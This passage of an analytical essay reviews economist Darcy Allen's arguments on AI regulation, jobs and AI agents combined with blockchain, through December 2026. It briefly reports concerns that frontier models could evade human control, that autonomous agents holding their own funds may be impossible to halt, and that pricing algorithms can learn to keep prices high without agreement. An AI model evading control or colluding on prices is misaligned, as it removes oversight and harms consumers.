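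The submission does not address catastrophic risk. Allen, Berg and Lane cited the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 as an example of calls to slow AI down. The letter asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems, partly because its signatories feared losing control of civilisation. Trial and error is a poor guide when a mistake cannot be reversed. The complaint about visible harms does not apply either, because this harm, like the benefits, lies in the future. A pause may still be unwise, for example because other countries would carry on, but that requires a different argument.

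### The Senate committee and the government's response

Allen, Berg and Lane sent a parallel submission to a federal inquiry by the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which reported in November 2024. In *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the report's chapter on risk and regulation, the committee quoted them on bias and hallucinations to explain how the technology works. It then drew nearly the opposite conclusion from theirs, as it thought generative models might be unsuitable for some high-risk settings because they are creative and hard to explain.

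The committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The law would define high risk by general principles, with a list of examples that included general-purpose systems such as large language models. Their developers would face stricter requirements for testing, transparency and accountability. These requirements raise the same concern about competition as licensing would. The committee replied that firms with the resources to build such models could afford to comply. That is a fair answer for Google, Amazon and Meta, which had frustrated the senators by avoiding questions about their training data. It is less convincing for a small group that publishes an open model and earns little from it.

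The senators also discussed the subject that was missing from the New South Wales submission. They said "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, might be able to help design chemical weapons or evade human control, and called preventing catastrophic uses a key consideration for regulation.

The government took more than a year to respond. In its response, tabled on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) said that existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, would remain the foundation for dealing with AI. It did not commit to the dedicated law. It put $29.8 million over four years into an AI Safety Institute, which will test frontier models and advise ministers but will not be a regulator. It also promised narrower measures, including a duty of care for online platforms and restrictions on access to apps that create fake nude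 images.

This is much closer to what Allen, Berg and Lane wanted than to what the committee recommended. Broadcasters, financial firms and the technology industry had also asked the government to rely on existing law, so the outcome is not evidence that the three persuaded anyone. Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, accused the government of ignoring the physical dangers of advanced AI and moving too slowly to keep up in his letter to it, *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*. The first charge is a little strong given the institute's testing role, but the institute cannot regulate, so it will have to persuade someone else to act on what it finds.

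### Productivity, autonomy and jobs

Allen, Berg and Lane's claims about work are the easiest to test. They expected "staggering" productivity gains and cited an experiment with management consultants as showing gains across the board. Consultants who used AI finished 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work of 40 per cent higher quality.

Those figures are correct, but they do not hold "across the board". They come from an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran with 758 people from Boston Consulting Group, and they cover only the 18 tasks that suited the AI, such as devising and marketing a new shoe. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also designed a task that did not suit it, in which consultants used a spreadsheet and staff interviews to decide which of a company's brands to invest in. The interviews contained clues that changed the meaning of the numbers,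 and consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The paper is called *Navigating the jagged technological frontier* because the tasks that AI handles well and badly can look equally hard. The result also matters for the agency cost thesis, because many of these skilled professionals accepted a wrong answer even though they had every chance to check it.

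Allen, Berg and Lane also argued that generative AI would not take jobs en masse because it needs a person to write prompts, judge the answers and try again, which they called "co-production". This described ChatGPT well in 2023 but soon became outdated. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with 50% success. In March 2025 METR put the best system's time horizon at about an hour and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would reach a full working day by the end of 2026, and progress has since been faster.

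A person still chooses the task, and the system fails half the time. METR tested mainly software tasks with checkable answers, and much office work has no such answers. But when a system can carry out a task that long by itself, nobody has to write a prompt at each step.

Carrigan (2026), in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, quoted an account by Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the consultant experiment, of asking a new model for a map and watching it make hundreds of small choices without him. In the same post, Mollick wrote, "I no longer steer; I commission." He still judged the result, so part of co-production survives, but the constant back and forth that Allen, Berg and Lane thought would keep people in work is shrinking.

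They also argued that AI would mostly replace "tasks not jobs". The Senate committee quoted this passage too, in Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*. But replacing tasks can still eliminate jobs. If AI takes over 40 per cent of the work of five clerks, three clerks can do the rest. All five keep their jobs only if the lower cost of the work increases demand for it, which happens only in some industries.

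The official Australian evidence supports them so far. In its 2026 response, the Australian Government cited a 2025 analysis by Jobs and Skills Australia, its workforce advisory agency, which found that only 4 per cent of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation. The agency saw no large-scale displacement and did not expect the biggest effects on employment for at least a decade. That forecast deserves less confidence than the finding about the present, because the agency based its analysis on the abilities of GPT-4, released in March 2023. Exposure figures can also miss a slower loss of entry-level jobs. Several witnesses told the Senate committee that AI might take over the simple work that apprentices and trainees start with. A firm that stops hiring trainees displaces no existing workers, so the people it would have hired do not appear in a count of lost jobs.

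## Institutional acceleration and AI agents, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Allen gave a keynote in Jakarta on what he called the "supertransition", a deep economic change that he attributed to several new technologies arriving at once. He had mostly written about blockchain and AI separately, but in this talk he said the two "combine to create new types of autonomous economic agents that act on your behalf" by using smart contracts and cryptocurrencies. According to RMIT's *We are on the cusp of a technology-driven ‘supertransition’*, he also expected entrepreneurs to build global companies at much lower cost, and warned that existing laws and public services could not keep up.

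Early versions of these agents already existed. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) recounts that Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, had announced a transaction between AI agents with their own wallets that summer. Within months one agent had reportedly become a millionaire by holding a joke currency called $GOAT, and tokens linked to AI agents were together worth more than $70 billion. Those sums reflect what speculators would pay for the tokens, not how much agents had found that was useful to buy or sell.

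### From five technologies to new institutions

Six months after the speech, Allen, Berg and Potts (2025) set out the theory in an 88-page book, *Institutional Acceleration*. They argue that a cluster of digital technologies is speeding up the creation and replacement of economic institutions. The cluster consists of AI, blockchain, quantum computing, cryptography and low-earth orbit infrastructure. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems, such as factoring very large numbers, far faster than ordinary computers could. Cryptography includes secret messages, digital signatures and ways to prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. Low-earth orbit infrastructure mostly means satellites that bring fast internet to places without cables.

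Allen and colleagues discuss the technologies first, then their combinations, and then the resulting institutions and how people adapt to them. They argue that studying the technologies one at a time leads to misunderstanding, because the new institutional possibilities come from combining them. Five technologies allow 26 combinations of two or more, and a sixth would raise that to 57. The economist Martin Weitzman, whom they cite, built a theory of growth on this kind of arithmetic in 1998. He suggested that growth might be limited by people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, rather than by a shortage of ideas.

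The arithmetic makes the thesis look slightly stronger than it is, because the five technologies are not independent. Blockchains depend on cryptography, including the digital signatures that let people prove a coin is theirs to spend. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private keys that protect most cryptocurrencies today, so developers will have to replace these signatures before anyone builds one.

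Allen, Berg and Potts also argue that these technologies differ from those of earlier revolutions because they change how people coordinate, not how they organise things. A power loom lets a weaver make more cloth, while a shared ledger may let the weaver sell it to a stranger abroad without a bank's guarantee. Davidson and colleagues made the same argument about blockchain alone in 2018.

The contrast with the past is overdrawn. After the transatlantic telegraph opened in 1866, news of cotton prices crossed between Liverpool and New York within a day instead of taking about ten, and merchants changed how they traded. AI also changes production directly, for example by writing software. In Jakarta, Allen made the safer claim that the combinations offered new ways to organise people and trade, "not just physical things".

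The book's last claim is that institutional acceleration brings more computation and knowledge into the economy. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues of what AI agents may do to markets, gives an example that fits this claim well. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley devised a method for matching two groups, such as job seekers and employers. Each job seeker applies to her favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until every job seeker either has a match or has no employers left to apply to. No job seeker and employer will then both prefer each other to their own matches.

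The method requires everyone to rank all their options, but few people would rank a thousand employers. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to work out such rankings from conversation and past choices. A job market could then use details of people's preferences that wages and job titles leave out, and do the computation needed to act on them.

### A purchase by an AI agent

Suppose a small coffee roaster in Melbourne tells an AI agent to buy 500 kilograms of unroasted beans from the highlands of Papua New Guinea for no more than $5,000. The agent finds a growers' cooperative that relies on satellite internet, translates its offer from Tok Pisin, compares it with forty others and agrees on a price of $4,500. Both sides sign with private keys, so each can prove what the other agreed to. A smart contract takes the roaster's money in stablecoins and releases half when the shipping company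 records the beans aboard at the port of Lae, and half when they reach Melbourne. Without using quantum computing, the trade has saved the roaster a week of emails and the cooperative a broker's commission.

Older institutions are still involved at almost every stage. The roaster needs a bank or an exchange to turn dollars into stablecoins, and the cooperative needs one to turn them into kina and pay its pickers. The company that issues the stablecoins can also freeze them. The issuers Circle and Tether both do so in response to sanctions requests, according to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of research and industry practice. (Sarah Allen, its first author, is a different researcher.)

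As with the container of beef, the smart contract is only as reliable as its outside data. An "oracle", the service that supplies such data, can verify a message's source but not its truth, as Sarah Allen and colleagues note, so someone still has to open the sacks and check for mould.

If the beans are bad and the contract has already paid, the roaster has to negotiate or sue. He cannot hold the agent responsible in court. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that current agents have no legal identity and cannot hold assets. Coinbase's agents had wallets, but controlling the key to money is different from legally owning it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) draws on North and Ostrom, as Allen does, to argue that an economy of agents needs blockchain rules that hold without a sovereign to enforce them. Code can enforce such rules on the $4,500 locked in the contract, but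 it cannot make a cooperative replace bad beans.

The agent could also have bought the coffee through an online marketplace that takes cards and refunds unhappy buyers, so most of the saving in this example comes from AI.

Blockchain has a better case in very small payments. The designers of the web reserved an error code, 402, for pages that required payment, but charging a few cents a page never caught on. Cryptocurrencies lowered the fees, but people still disliked having to decide whether each page was worth the money. An agent can make that decision thousands of times within a budget its owner sets. If the roaster's agent buys 300 price and weather reports at one cent each, the reports cost $3, while a card fee of 30 cents on each would add $90. A protocol called x402 now lets software make such payments, overwhelmingly in stablecoins. It competes with ordinary middlemen such as Cloudflare,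 which handles traffic for many websites, lets them charge AI companies' crawlers for access, and can collect the money itself.

### Larger markets or larger firms

Shahidi and colleagues agree with Allen that AI agents may make markets much cheaper to use, but they are less sure that everyone will gain. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, applicants send more of them, and employers spend more time finding the right person. They also note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely did not happen.

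Whether the economy becomes more open, as Allen predicted, depends partly on who supplies the agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that the customer brings from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends to customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. The roaster's own agent can compare every marketplace, though a marketplace can shut it out. A marketplace's agent probably works better on that marketplace's site, but it may steer him towards the sellers that earn the marketplace the most.

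Hadfield and Koh (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Coase's reasoning does not imply that cheaper market transactions favour markets, because AI may also lower the cost of running a firm. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a year on finding and managing an outside supplier, and would spend $12,000 on supervising the same work in-house. It buys from the supplier. If AI cuts these costs to $6,000 and $4,000 respectively, the company will bring the work in-house, even though using the market has become cheaper.

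Hadfield and Koh think the second cost could fall a long way. Firms can grow only so large because people can pass on only some of what they know and mostly dislike work. AI agents share information almost instantly and need not shirk, and a firm whose agents learn from their own output may also keep getting cheaper to run as it grows. This suggests a few very large firms rather than the many new global companies Allen described in Jakarta. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), which also uses Coase and North, takes a position between these two views. It treats the outcome as depending on existing institutions, so the same technology might spread its benefits widely in one country and enrich whoever controls the rules of exchange in another.

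Agents could also distort prices. Hadfield and Koh expect agents working from incomplete instructions to buy some things their owners would not have chosen. In a large market, these mistakes do little harm to prices if they are independent and cancel out. If a thousand agents each misjudge a product's value to their owners by about $10 in random directions, the average error is about 30 cents. If they all run on the same model and overvalue it by $10, the average error is $10. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from experiments and real markets that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners.

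These problems support one part of Allen's argument, that a digital economy will need new institutions. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) goes further than he did, arguing that all theories of economic organisation come from observing only human beings, and that different institutions may suit software that can be copied. Employers compete to hire a good accountant because she can work for only one of them at a time. Every employer can have a copy of a good accounting agent, but the computing power to run it and the time to check its work remain scarce.

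Sarah Allen and colleagues give the best argument for including blockchain in these institutions. Business between people relies on countless unwritten rules, which AI agents do not reliably follow. Blockchain developers have spent years designing systems for strangers who follow only written rules, and these systems work by making bad behaviour impossible or expensive. But someone still has to write the rules. An agent working from incomplete instructions may accept an incomplete agreement, which a smart contract will then carry out to the letter. Combining agents with smart contracts is safest for simple dealings such as payments, where the parties can say exactly what they want.

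### What would count against acceleration

The supertransition thesis makes two claims that can be tested separately. The first is that the technologies achieve more together than apart. Suppose an AI agent alone saves the roaster 20 hours a month and a blockchain alone saves him 2. If the two together save him 22, combining them has added nothing. For the thesis to hold, the combined gain must exceed the sum of the separate gains in many industries.

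Few people have published comparisons of this kind. Sarah Allen and colleagues criticised the industry for concentrating on showing that its systems work, and asked it to compare them with centralised alternatives. They judged AI and crypto to be "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration". They found that decentralisation had so far been used in AI agents mainly to manage payments. Darcy Allen named this use in Jakarta, but it is a small part of what he and his co-authors expect.

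The second claim, about speed, is better tested by how long a new arrangement takes to become a normal way of doing business than by the number of new institutions, because anyone can launch a token in an afternoon. Bank of America launched the card that became Visa in 1958, and by 1970 about 16 per cent of American families had a bank credit card. Ethereum made smart contracts widely available in 2015, and eleven years later few families or shops use one to buy or sell anything. One comparison is not enough to settle the question, and AI agents with wallets have existed for only about two years. But if agents in the early 2030s still pay mainly through cards, bank accounts and platforms, AI will have transformed a great deal of work without accelerating institutions in the way the book describes.

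Allen's claims about regulation are better supported. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, notes that the people who wrote the rules for cryptocurrency did not foresee software making financial transactions without human involvement, and that policy is still adapting. Governments have adapted in part by extending existing law. For instance, the European Union extended its product liability rules to software in 2024.

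Harder cases include the "unstoppable autonomous agents" that Sarah Allen and colleagues warn of, which hold their own money and run on infrastructure that no single party can switch off. A bank can suspend a customer's account, but there may be nobody who can halt such an agent on a blockchain or reverse its payments. Spending caps and automatic cut-offs would help, but only if someone builds them in beforehand. In Jakarta, Darcy Allen called for "new mechanisms to evolve regulatory frameworks". His long-held preference for experimenting first suits these agents poorly because nobody can stop them.

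### Position in December 2026

Allen, still an associate professor at RMIT, will join the university's Academic Board as an elected member in 2027. From 2024 to 2026 he was a director of the Digital Economy Council of Australia, an industry association for blockchain and digital-asset companies, so he had a formal tie to the industry when the book came out.

His RMIT profile lists five books and more than 30 peer-reviewed articles and chapters, with over 3,000 citations. His h-index is 26 (26 of his works have at least 26 citations each). He has appeared as an expert witness before parliamentary inquiries eight times, and parliamentary and government reports have cited him more than 70 times. These figures cover all his subjects, including red tape and digital assets, so they are a poor measure of the influence of his AI work.

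Apart from *Institutional Acceleration*, he appears to have published little on AI in 2025 and 2026. In 2024 he wrote a working paper with Julian Waters-Lynch, Potts and Berg on "shadow user innovation", in which employees work out their own uses for generative AI. His newest supervised research project, dated 3 September 2026, is on how business investment in AI, quantum computing, blockchain and other new technologies could raise Australia's productivity growth. If it compares firms that adopted one of these technologies with firms that adopted several, it could provide some of the evidence still missing for the supertransition.
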